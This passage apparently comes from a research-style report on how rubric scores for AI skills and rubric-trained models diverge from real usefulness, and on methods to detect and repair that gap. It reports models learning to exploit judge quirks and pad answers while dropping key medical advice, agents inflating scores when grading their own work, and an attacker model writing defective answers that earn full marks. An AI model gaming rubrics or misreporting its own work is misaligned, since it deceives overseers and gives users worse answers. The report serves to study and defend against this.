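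Choosing a version by its gap instead of its training score gave only a small improvement in these experiments. Across the three model sizes trained with the weak medical judge, the version with the best gap had a panel score at most 0.13% below that of the best version available, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for the version with the best training score.

Two other explanations for the result seem unlikely. The panel's scores for the answers written with the rubric stayed high and stable, so a decline in those answers probably didn't close the gap. A general increase in answer length probably didn't close it either, because answers grew most in the runs with the weak judge, where the gap stopped closing.

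Like the panel, the measure takes the rubric as its standard, so it misses problems the rubric doesn't cover. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, yet judges who could not see the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers to the trained model's. The method also requires access to the model's log-probabilities, which commercial services often don't provide. It is mainly useful to people who train models, since installing a skill leaves the model unchanged.

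### Looking for a habit that spreads

Sometimes the only evidence is a log of past answers and their scores. Wang and colleagues tested whether that is enough for detection, using the six runs in which a model had learned to exploit a quirk they had planted in the judge. They knew roughly when each model had begun exploiting it. They gave the detectors the questions, rubrics, answers, step numbers and scores, but did not reveal the quirk.

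The researchers' detector is an agent that compares early answers with late ones, guesses at a shortcut, counts how often it appears and then narrows down when it took hold. Across six runs, the best version's estimates of that point fell a total of 11 steps outside the ranges the researchers considered correct. Claude Code, tested on the same task with four different models, missed by totals of 80 to 329 steps. Monitors that examined one step at a time raised no alarm in three of the six runs, and showing them the scores did not help. A little self-praise looks harmless in a single answer, and the pattern is visible only across answers from different times.

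Some of the correct ranges were wide (one ran from step 301 to step 443), so an agent did not always need to be precise. Each run also had only one planted quirk. The comparison covers only runs in which hacking occurred, so it measures how well the detectors date the problem rather than how often they raise false alarms. The basic procedure is still easy for a skill's author to apply, by comparing the outputs of the first and latest versions and counting whatever has become more common.

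### Editing an answer and watching the score

An edit test needs no training run. The tester makes an edit whose effect on the answer's quality is already known, then checks whether the score changes to match. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applied this test to the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, scoring each answer with the usual weighted sum before and after the edit.

| Edit to the answer | What it does for the patient | Change in score |
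|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | Almost nothing | +7.3 |
| Name only the general topic | Nothing | −0.4 |
| Satisfy a criterion in part | A little good | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | Harm | +0.3 |
| Delete the key recommendation | Harm | −0.9 |
| Paraphrase the answer | Nothing | +1.1 |

The paraphrase control shows that rewording alone moves the score by about a point, so the penalty for deleting the key recommendation is too small to distinguish from no penalty. Naming an item raises the score by much more than that, with a 95% interval from 5.9 to 8.7 points. If the effects are additive, an answer that drops its main advice and mentions one more item scores about 6 points higher.

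The edit test did not predict the effects of training. Naming an item raised the score by 2.4 points in dialogue and 1.3 in writing (not clearly different from zero), and lowered it by 0.8 in science. Yet training reduced appropriateness more in science than in dialogue. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes this to a second incentive, since adding correct but unrequested material raised the score by 10.8 to 22.7 points in all four fields. But that incentive was stronger in writing than in science, and writing improved after training. An edit test can therefore show that a shortcut raises the score, but finding out whether a model learned the shortcut and whether its answers got worse requires examining the trained model's answers.

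The researchers also used edits to test a new criterion, which required an answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. The judge marked this criterion unmet for 54.0% of the original answers. Adding terms from the rubric raised the figure to 81.7%, but deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1%, hardly more than a paraphrase did (56.3%). The criterion mostly caught padding and largely missed the removal of an answer's main advice, even though its wording seems to cover that.

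The clinical errors that Farrow and colleagues planted and the wrong numbers in Scale AI's audit were also edit tests. A registry could test its own review the same way, by replacing one command in a good skill with a wrong one or adding a useless table to a bad skill.

A weak result can be misleading, because deleting an answer's key advice can't lower the score if the answer never earned credit for that advice. The edit may also change more than its author intended, especially if a model makes it.

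### Removing the evidence for a credit

Evidence deletion avoids part of that problem by starting with credits that a judge has already given. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) took 1,000 answers from training that a judge had each credited with meeting a particular criterion. GPT-5.5 made two edited copies of each answer. It removed everything that could satisfy the criterion from one copy, leaving the general statements around it, and removed general statements from the other, leaving the required content. Two judges then marked the original and both copies.

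| Judge | Credits that survived removal of the required content | Credits that survived removal of general statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The last column is the control, since any edit may change a judge's verdict. For GPT-4o-mini, removing the content the criterion required had an effect only 11 points larger than removing filler. For GPT-5.4-mini, the difference was 25 points. So even the better judge usually still gave credit after the required content was removed.

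In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions and never asks, but the judge still marks the criterion as met.

The percentages depend on how thoroughly GPT-5.5 removed the evidence. If it left a hint behind, a judge could reasonably still give credit, and the survival rate would be too high. Some of the original answers may also have lacked the required content, in which case the judge was already wrong to give credit before the deletion. A person should check a sample of the edits before relying on the result.

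Deletion can also test the criteria themselves. According to *PReMISE* (2026), Arabzadeh and colleagues used random sentence deletion in 2024 to decide which criteria to remove from a rubric. For a skill, the edit is often easy to make and verify. If a criterion requires a valid workflow file, someone can break the file and have the judge mark the work again.

### Auditing the rubric

Some faults are visible before any agent runs. Tessl's *phase3 download scenarios*, a set of instructions for agents that prepare skill evaluations, has the agent read each task beside its rubric and look for three problems. Tessl also has an exercise with made-up examples of them:

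- Answer leakage: the task gives away what the rubric checks. In one example, the task says to use a package called `@iarna/toml` and to set `format_version = 2`, and the criteria check for exactly those things. The remedy is to remove the details from the task or drop the criteria.
- Double counting: two criteria reward one action. In another example, 15 points go to using a function called `componentDidCatch` and 15 more to catching rendering errors, which is what that function does. The remedy is to merge them.
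- Free points: almost any answer meets the criterion. Tessl's example is 5 points for making no unrelated changes. The remedy is to delete it.

These faults affect skill lift differently. Free points raise scores equally with and without the skill, so they make an agent look better without changing the lift. Leaked answers raise the no-skill baseline and can make a useful skill look worthless. Double counting exaggerates the difference the skill makes, as in the Hugging Face example, where four criteria depended on knowing the same new commands.

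An audit can miss faults in a rubric that looks careful. The rubric for Tessl's exercise gives 10 points for stating that the one sound example is acceptable and another 10 for not wrongly criticising it. This is double counting, because an agent that earns the first 10 will nearly always earn the second. The second 10 also take almost no effort to earn, since an agent gets them even if it never mentions the example.

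Answers can leak into the skill as well as into the task. *SkillRevise* (2026) describes a manual audit of skills that a model had revised after seeing its own failures. The auditors looked for answers to particular tasks, facts from hidden tests and shortcuts that would work only once. They allowed general guidance learned from the same failures. The distinction takes judgement, because users may also need to know about a file format that one test requires.

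Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built several of these checks into how they wrote the rubrics for *SkillForgeBench*. They kept the reference answers out of the agent's workspace. Two experts reviewed every draft rubric, splitting criteria that combined several requirements, removing trivial points about formatting and stating exactly what counts as a pass. But a model had drafted the criteria by comparing a run that used the skill with one that didn't, so the criteria concentrate on whatever the skill changed, and careful wording does not remove that circularity.

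The marks need auditing too. *Evaluating Agent Skills for Version-Specific Plugin Migration* (2026) reports that a review changed the marks on two criteria for an answer produced without the skill, cutting its score from 87.5 to 62.5. The matching answer with the skill stayed at 100, so the lift on that pair rose from 12.5 to 37.5 points. In another pair, the answer with the skill lost 10 points because it proposed a different remedy from the narrow one in the rubric. According to the study, the low mark does not prove the remedy would fail. Checking only the surprising scores, or only the runs with a skill, could therefore introduce a new bias.

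#### When agents grade their own work

BuidlGuidl's 60-point score inflation is the clearest example of a broken grading process. The group first tested four skills by having a separate agent grade the work on about ten yes/no criteria per skill. To save time in the next round, it let each agent grade its own work. The no-skill runs then got perfect scores, which would have meant the skills made no difference. For the third round, BuidlGuidl went back to separate graders.

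| Skill | No skill, separate grader (1 run) | No skill, self-graded (2 runs) | No skill, separate grader again (average of 5 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| drizzle | 0/10 | 10/10 | 1.0/10 |
| x402 | 5/10 | 10/10 | 3.8/10 |
| ponder | 5/10 | 10/10 | 6.8/10 |
| eip-5792 | 6/10 | 10/10 | 5.0/10 |

BuidlGuidl found two causes. The agents had to know the criteria to grade themselves, so they read them before writing any code and used them as instructions. They also gave themselves credit for what they had meant to do. For example, one agent passed itself on a criterion about network names because its code contained the right name as a fallback value. Because both causes were present together, the 60 points don't show how much self-grading alone inflates scores.

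A smaller leak also came from a file that listed the skills with one-line descriptions. Every agent could see this file, so agents without the drizzle skill could still read the name of the library that skill recommends. BuidlGuidl removed the list for the third round, in which agents averaged 97% with the skills and 42% without them.

Even with separate grading, the criteria had gaps. In a later round, a skill for ERC-20, a standard for digital tokens on Ethereum, raised the score by only 5 points. A colleague with years of experience tried the skill by hand and found its code clearly better because it used current conventions, which none of the criteria covered. BuidlGuidl wrote four new criteria based on those observations. Agents met two of them in all three runs with the skill and in none without it. The other two showed no difference. BuidlGuidl chose these criteria after seeing where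 the skill did well, which favours the skill, so the new scores are not a fair estimate of its lift. But they do show that the original criteria missed something an expert considered important.

### Checks from outside the rubric

Unlike most of these methods, a rubric-free comparison does not assume that the rubric describes good work correctly. A model or a person sees two outputs for the same task, in random order and without the rubric, and picks the better one. The comparison needs only the system's output and a baseline, such as the output of an earlier version or of an agent without the skill. Anthropic's skill-creator tool includes agents that make such comparisons without knowing which version produced which output. It also starts every run with a clean context, so nothing carries over between runs.

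Rubric-free judging exposed the preference reversal in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run. Rubric-free ratings fell after all four of their training runs. On the seven-point scale, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge, more than twice as far as with the strong one. This comparison alone can't separate judge errors from missing criteria, because both affect the result. If a stronger panel also rejects the new credits given by the training judge, that judge is at fault. If the panel accepts them and the rubric-free judges still prefer the old answers, the rubric probably leaves something out.

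That inference assumes the rubric-free judges have good taste. They may prefer shorter or more polished work, and two judges can disagree almost completely, as they did about the science answers. They may also be unable to tell whether code runs, so a test is a better outside check for a skill that produces software.

One check is to score the same outputs against held-out criteria, as the medical experiments did with the physicians' consensus criteria. These criteria work best when the person who writes them has seen neither the skill nor the original rubric. Another check is to keep the scoring method and test the skill on held-out tasks, which is how Piao and colleagues found that most tuned skills lost some of their gains. Neither check replaces the other, because a skill that merely suits the rubric can still do well on new tasks with the same kind of rubric, and a skill fitted to a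 few tasks can do well on those tasks under new criteria.

### What a gap says about intent

A gap between two measures is evidence that at least one is faulty, but not that anyone tried to cheat. The models in these experiments never saw the rubrics they trained on, and a skill's author may only have run an automatic tuning tool.

Gaps also exist before any optimisation. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges marked answers from a model not yet trained on any rubric. On 27.5% of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed the answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it. After training, the figure rose to between 44% and 46%. The initial 27.5% reflects how the two judges differ, and only the increase suggests that training exploited the difference. Accusing someone of cheating would require evidence of what they knew and did, such as a record of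 edits made only to collect points.

| Method | Access needed | Fault detected |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation rate | Answers from successive versions, the rubric and a stronger panel | The judge gives more and more credit for criteria that the answers don't meet |
| Self-internalization gap | The model's log-probabilities and the rubric | Training no longer brings the model closer to what the rubric asks for |
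| Early and late answers | A dated record of answers and scores | A shortcut is spreading |
| Edit test | Sample answers, the rubric and the judge | The score rewards worthless additions or ignores harmful changes |
| Evidence deletion | Credited answers, the criteria and the judge | The judge gives credit without evidence |
| Rubric audit | The task, the rubric and the skill | Leaked answers, double counting or free points |
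| Separate grading | The finished work and the criteria | Agents inflate their own scores |
| Rubric-free comparison | Two outputs for each task | The work got worse in ways the rubric or judge missed |
| Held-out criteria | Existing outputs and independently written criteria | The rubric omits something important |
| Held-out tasks | The system and new tasks | The gains depend on the tasks used for tuning |

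## Can better rubrics solve the problem?

Some evidence supports the fourth view, that rubrics are sound but often badly made. In the medical training runs, researchers recovered more than a third of the lost appropriateness by changing only how the judge's verdicts were converted into a score. A rubric that Huang and colleagues built from measured lift also helped a judge identify useful skills. On this view, scores mislead because the formula lets easy points replace essential ones, a system learns to exploit a fixed list, or the criteria leave out what matters, and people can fix all three problems.

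### Making criteria stand or fall together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a fix called ProRubric. Before training, a model sorts a rubric's 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task, then rewrites each group as a short paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which names a flaw, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the answer fail that group regardless of the rest of the answer. The judge then gives each group a single yes or no.

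Let Wₖ be the total weight of the criteria in group k. Let gₖ be 1 if all of them hold and the failure clause does not apply, and 0 otherwise. For n groups,

score = 100 × (W₁g₁ + W₂g₂ + … + Wₙgₙ) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ)

This reverses the order of the two answers about the sick baby, where Q had beaten P by 8 to 6 without telling the parent to go to hospital. P gets 4 points for meeting all four criteria on urgency and none for its two incomplete groups. Q gets only 3 points, for complete advice on home care. However, if Q added one more piece of background information, it would complete the background group too and lead by 6 to 4. Although points can no longer make up for a missed criterion in the same group, points from one group can still make up for failing another.

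Grouping also changes what a model gains by learning to meet one more criterion. If the criteria are independent, raising one criterion's probability by d raises the expected score by

100 × Wₖ × d × (probability that the rest of the group holds) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ)

Suppose a model learns to add a reminder to every answer instead of one in five, and the reminder belongs to a group of three among ten equal criteria. Weighted-sum scoring adds 8 points. Grouped scoring adds more when the reminder completes an otherwise good answer. The gain is about 2 points if the model meets each of the other two criteria 30% of the time, and about 19 if it meets each 90% of the time.

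The table gives appropriateness, the score on the physicians' consensus criteria.

| Model | Trained on a weighted sum | Trained with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.5 | 45.8 |

The smaller model's coverage also rose, from 32.1 with the weighted sum to 35.0. It answered "My baby has a fever" in about 5,300 characters, half the length of the earlier reply, and met both physicians' criteria.

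ProRubric is clearly better than the weighted sum here, but it may still be worse than no training. The smaller model ended well below its untrained score of 54.1. In the runs that the researchers checked every 50 steps, ProRubric's appropriateness score was still 50.3 at step 50, compared with 35.9 for the weighted sum, but fell to 35.3 by the end. Answers averaged 9,800 characters, because completing another group still raises the reward. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the ProRubric model's answers over the untrained model's by 132 to 64, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's by 162 to 40.

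It is also unclear how much the strict rule contributes. In medicine, three alternatives did as well: a single overall mark out of ten for the original list (36.7), partial credit for each group (36.3), and one paragraph covering everything (36.9). All three avoid scoring each criterion alone and adding up the results. In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while the other changes to the original criteria recovered at most 3.2, so the combination of grouping and rewriting may matter more there.

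The edit test gives another reason for caution. With ProRubric, recommending a needless high-risk test lowered an answer's score by 5.8 points instead of raising it by 0.3. But deleting the key recommendation still lowered the score by only 2.2 points, about one point more than a paraphrase changes it. This may be because many of the answers had already failed the relevant group and had no credit left to lose.

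### Changing which criteria count

When a rubric scores the same criterion at every training step, it keeps rewarding a model for any shortcut that satisfies that criterion. Yang and colleagues propose a fix called Rubric Dropout, which scores answers on a random subset of the criteria and draws a new subset at each step. It uses the same subset for all answers to a question so that they can be compared fairly. The final evaluation uses the full rubric.

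Dropout doesn't change what is rewarded on average, but it makes the reward noisier. The noise is greatest for an answer that is better than the others on only one criterion and smallest for one that is better on many. Yang and colleagues suggest that this slows the learning of shortcuts more than it slows general improvement, though they call this an intuition, not an established mechanism.

The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger judge, mark the models' answers on separate benchmarks. The scores are averages from training steps 400 to 600, when hacking was well under way.

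| Model | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, about half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, about half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

The science results are fairly encouraging, but the medical gains are small given that most experiments were run only once. Yang and colleagues repeated the 4B medical run with dropout, and the second run averaged 23.1, no better than the result with the full rubric. This removes most of the support for the largest medical gain in the table.

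Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the 8B model fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 with dropout. The full-rubric run had peaked at 67.5, ten points above dropout's later average, so stopping training in time would have helped more than dropout did. But a developer needs a better judge to know when to stop, while dropout requires no extra judging.

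Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria test the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group as a unit. This scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than dropping criteria separately, but the 2.8-point gain comes from the repeated 4B medical runs. In the earlier pair of those runs, grouping scored 1.1 points lower.

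### Looking for loopholes before training

Neither repair adds a criterion that the author forgot. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find the gaps in advance. Their method, RubricArmor, has language models repeat two steps:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should get full marks despite a serious defect. The attack succeeds only if the judge gives it full marks and a separate model confirms the defect.
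2. A repairer revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the valid criteria have survived.

The loop ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the name of the capital, so the answer got full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

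The researchers first tested the rubrics without training anything. They used nine sets of paired answers in which one answer was known to be better, and counted how often the rubric scored that answer higher. RubricArmor's rubrics were right 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad answer. The rubrics hardly grew, so the gain came from better criteria rather than a longer list.

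Which model wrote the rubric mattered more than the repair loop. On JudgeBench, one of the sources of paired answers, RubricArmor raised the accuracy of rubrics written by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 62.1% to 73.6%. Rubrics written by GLM-5.1 scored 85.4% as first drafts and 86.3% after repair.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three models with rubrics for 2,000 user requests, and RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. Some leads were tiny. On one benchmark, Qwen3-4B's length-adjusted win rate was 42.43% after training with RubricArmor and 42.15% after training with a simple checklist method. The researchers did not measure how much the trained models exploited each rubric, so the evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking is indirect.

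Another way to find missing criteria is to compare very good answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Chasing the Tail*, 2025) show mathematically that scoring errors among the highest-scoring answers do the most damage in training, because training shifts a model exponentially toward those answers. Their method uses GPT-4.1 to identify what separates the two best answers under the current rubric, then turns that difference into a new or sharper criterion.

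An 8B model trained on medical questions with a first-draft rubric won 21.7% of comparisons against a stronger model. The win rate was 26.5% when the rubric was revised using one comparison of two excellent answers, and 34.4% when it was revised using four comparisons of excellent answers from varied models. Revising the rubric by comparing two merely good answers barely helped, with a win rate of 22.4%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and picked the winners, so some of the gain may reflect its own preferences. The score on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, also rose from 30.0 to 35.1.

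### Paying only for supported content

Better criteria don't help much if the judge credits answers that don't meet them. Fan and Yoon found in an evidence-deletion test that judges often do this, and they designed MetaRubric to prevent it. For each criterion, the judge gives three scores from 0 to 1: whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether evidence supports that content. The answer's credit for that criterion is the lowest of the three. If a judge gives 1 for satisfaction but 0.2 for content, the answer gets at most 0.2.

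MetaRubric also adapts the rubric during training. After each stage, it gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model fails most often, within limits that stop an optional point from outweighing an essential one. It also rewrites ambiguous criteria. For example, "considers the patient's location" could become "asks for the patient's location", which an answer can't satisfy by saying that guidelines vary. MetaRubric accepts a revision only if it keeps the original meaning and brings the judge's verdicts closer to a panel's on held-out answers.

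The most useful results are on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe, because scoring them needs no judge.

| Model | Ordinary rubric training | Best of three other training algorithms | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

MetaRubric beats ordinary training by 6.0 to 20.4 points, but other training algorithms achieved most of that gain. It beats the best of them by only 0.2 to 1.8 points, and Fan and Yoon trained each model once.

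They also tested whether the finished rubric alone was enough. Retraining Qwen3-4B on it raised accuracy on HealthBench-Hard from 8.8 to 9.0, while the full method reached 13.0. On a test about dental X-rays, the finished rubric produced about a fifth of the full method's gain. Ordinary training did better than the finished rubric on both benchmarks. The benefit therefore seems to come from adapting the reward to the model's current mistakes and from the evidence checks, not from producing a reusable rubric.

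### Criteria written by people

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the wording of a rubric matters. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had preferred one answer. Experts wrote a rubric for each request from the request alone, usually with four to six yes/no criteria. Judges then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the experts' rubric.

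| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Seven judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with the experts' rubrics than with their own. Extra computing did not close the gap. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four of its own rubrics and 46.8% with 32.

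The generated rubrics contained only 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria, and more than half of their own criteria matched nothing the experts had written. One request was for a program to convert any SQL database query into the format of another database, MongoDB. The experts' rubric required the answer to acknowledge that this was unrealistic and to state which queries it covered. The generated rubric required particular software libraries and a design pattern. It therefore favoured a program falsely presented as handling every query over an honest answer that covered only some.

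The gap is probably smaller on ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Without a rubric, two of the judges above did worse than chance. Even with the experts' rubrics, judges were wrong at least 15% of the time. In one case, the judge found that both answers failed an essential requirement, then chose the one that met four of the five criteria. This is the same error a weighted sum makes, although the judge had not been given a formula.

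### When more criteria make grading worse

One natural way to fix a vague rubric is to divide it into smaller criteria. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, by comparing models' grades with experts' grades. Five models graded work with the whole rubric in one prompt, and then with the rubric split up. On two benchmarks, a model had divided the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria. On the other two, the grading model marked each required item separately and added up the marks. The table shows how far the five models' grades were from the experts' on average, as a percentage of the grading scale.

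| Work graded | How the rubric was split | Error with the whole rubric | Error with the split rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays (PERSUADE) | Weighted subcriteria | 12.9 | 15.6 |
| Responses to harmful requests (HarmBench) | Weighted subcriteria | 11.9 | 25.7 |
| Agents' attempts to order DNA (TwistDNA) | Separate items | 5.8 | 9.2 |
| Written answers on biology (BioTAQ) | Separate items | 16.8 | 14.6 |

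Splitting the rubric increased the error for all five models on the first three benchmarks, though only negligibly for GPT-4.1 on the essays. On BioTAQ, it reduced the error for three of the five. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models have trouble handling many criteria at once. The kind of grade may also matter. The experts gave each essay a single mark from 1 to 6, so a judge that also gave a single mark was doing a more similar task, whereas BioTAQ's experts worked from lists of up to 22 items.

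These results come from older models that do not reason at length before answering, the newest being GPT-4.1. The results also measure accuracy on work that nobody had optimised for the rubric. A judge that gives one overall mark might be more easily swayed by style, and an author learns less from that mark about what to fix.

RAND's findings are compatible with RubricBench's. Grading got worse in RAND's essay and HarmBench experiments, where a model split a human rubric into smaller criteria, but verdicts got much better in RubricBench, where people wrote the small criteria. The number of criteria probably matters less than whether each one captures something that competent people care about.

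### Which repairs suit a public skill ranking

These papers tested their repairs on answers, not on a ranking of skills. A skill author who can read the rubric doesn't have to find its weaknesses by trial and error, so a repair that only makes them harder to learn, such as Rubric Dropout, loses most of its value. If a registry scored each skill on a random half of the rubric's equally weighted criteria, a skill written to meet all of them would still get full marks. Every other skill's expected score would stay the same, and the ranking would only become noisier. A registry could keep a pool of criteria secret and replace them after each round, but the protection would then come from the secrecy.

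Grouping happens during scoring, so it does carry over. Tessl's rubric that gives 9 points for a valid workflow file could group that criterion with everything that depends on the file running, so a broken file would lose all of those points. Arcade.dev already uses something like a failure clause when it gives an F to any skill with an embedded password. But grouping can't add a missing criterion, and Tessl's eight criteria for a skill's text don't cover whether the instructions are correct.

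Grouped scores are also coarser. Four groups of equal weight allow only five possible scores, so more skills would tie. That may be more justified than ranking them on a one-point difference, but one wrong verdict would move a skill's score by 25 points, which could place a good skill far too low.

MetaRubric's evidence rule would also suit a public benchmark, because an author who knows the rule still has to include the content. Its changing weights would be unsuitable because they follow the mistakes of one model, while a ranking has many entrants. The registry would also have to re-score every skill each time the weights changed to keep scores from different months comparable.

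RubricArmor is a closer match, since its attacker does what a cynical skill author would do. A registry could have an agent write useless skills that get full marks, then repair its rubric until they no longer do. The paired-answer results show that this kind of repair can improve grading without training, but not that the repaired rubric would withstand months of attempts by real authors. The registry would therefore have to repeat the process as new skills reached the top of its rankings.

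RubricBench suggests a simpler change, writing the criteria from the user's request before seeing the skill. Tessl takes its instruction-following criteria from the skill's own text. If they came from the request instead, a skill author who studied them would at least be studying what a user wanted. The request would have to include a team's house rules, or the rubric wouldn't test what an encoded-preference skill is meant to do. Experts can't write long rubrics for tens of thousands of skills, but short ones may be enough. Gemini 3 Flash chose the better answer 75.4% of the time with just two of the experts' criteria, and 58.0% with a full rubric it wrote itself.

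## What to do when the top-scoring skill is not the most useful

Better rubrics could make scores reflect usefulness more accurately, but users have to choose from the skills and rankings available now. Many rely on something simpler than a score, such as star counts, download totals or an agent's own recommendation.

### Popular skills that did not help

In September 2026, a software engineer had Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, implement the Zstd data-compression format in Rust. In one condition the agent got no added instructions. In 25 others it got a short instruction, usually to use a particular testing method or tool, and in the other four it got a skill about testing. The agent did 80 runs per condition at each of two effort levels, and the score was the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

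Codex had suggested three of the four skills when the engineer asked it to find relevant ones. All three scored below the condition with no added instructions, which scored well above average. One belongs to a collection with 250,000 stars on GitHub. Another, the official skill for a testing library called Hegel, cost 26% more at medium effort and 41% more at high effort than just telling the agent to use the library. The fourth skill was a few lines the engineer had written in a couple of minutes. It got the highest score, although agents almost never followed its instruction to recheck risky parts with a fresh context.

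The engineer was right to warn against reading much into the order. Telling the agent to make no mistakes scored slightly higher than telling it nothing, though the agent behaved the same way in both conditions. The skill from the popular collection scored just below the no-skill baseline. But agents never opened it in 7 of its 160 runs and opened it late in 9 more, and all 16 of those runs passed every test. The runs that used it early did worse than average. The skill may have done harm, but agents may also be more likely to ignore a skill when a run is going well.

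Stars measure the popularity of the whole collection, not a skill's benchmark performance. The experiment is therefore evidence that stars and an agent's recommendation were poor guides on one programming task, but it doesn't test whether choosing by rubric score would have worked better.

*OpenSkillEval* (Ying, Ai and colleagues, 2026) covered more kinds of work. The researchers picked 30 frequently downloaded skills and built 677 tasks in five areas: presentations, posters, websites, charts and data reports. Agents attempted the tasks with and without skills, and judges scored most aspects of the finished work from 1 to 5. Of the 18 skills for presentations, posters and websites, 7 scored higher on average than no skill, 1 tied and 10 scored lower. Many of the gaps were a few hundredths of a point. For charts and reports, skills raised the average by less than 0.04. Runs with skills generally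 used three to five times as many tokens as runs without them.

These results depend on the judges. Four researchers checked a sample of the scores and called only about 6% unreasonable. But they reviewed scores that a judge had already given and explained, and it is easier to agree with a score like that than to reach the same one by scoring the work from scratch.

### Would people accept the work?

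A more direct measure of usefulness is whether the people responsible for the work would accept it. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, tested this with fixes for SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 fixes that five models had written for three open-source projects. The fixes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know which fixes came from an AI, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

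METR also mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were an average of 24 percentage points lower than their test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected fixes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or failed to solve the problem.

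The ranking changed too. METR estimated the task length, measured by how long a person takes, at which each model succeeds half the time.

| Model | According to the tests | According to the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

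GPT-5 came second on the tests but tied for last in the maintainers' reviews, which found its code quality much weaker than that of the Claude models. METR cautions that the time estimates are unstable because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and the estimates extrapolate beyond them. The models are also more than a year old, and each had one attempt with no chance to respond to the review. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. A skill that taught an agent a project's conventions might therefore be very useful to maintainers without raising the agent's SWE-bench score.

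Lenient tests caused the gap between score and usefulness in that study, but rubrics written by experts can leave a similar gap. For *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) worked with 502 current and former investment bankers on 100 tasks, such as building a financial model. The average rubric has 150 criteria with weights from 1 to 10, and the judge agrees with bankers about as often as bankers agree with each other. GPT-5.4 scored highest of nine models, meeting a little over half of the criteria. Bankers who rated the models' work separately from the rubrics found none of it ready to send to a boss. Only 2% of GPT-5.4's submissions met every critical criterion, and even work that scores above 95 may not be fit to show a client. The top scorer is probably the best of the nine, but a banker would still have to redo or edit its work.

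People's acceptance is an imperfect measure too, as the 68% shows. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 proposed changes by agents and concluded that merge outcomes alone are not enough to judge an agent. Maintainers may reject a change because of the project's workflow, or accept one only after a person has helped repair it. They also accept changes that have not been shown to work. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for slow software, only one fix in nine included a performance test. In most of the merged fixes, the added tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they gave no evidence that the fix had any effect.

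### Five explanations and how to tell them apart

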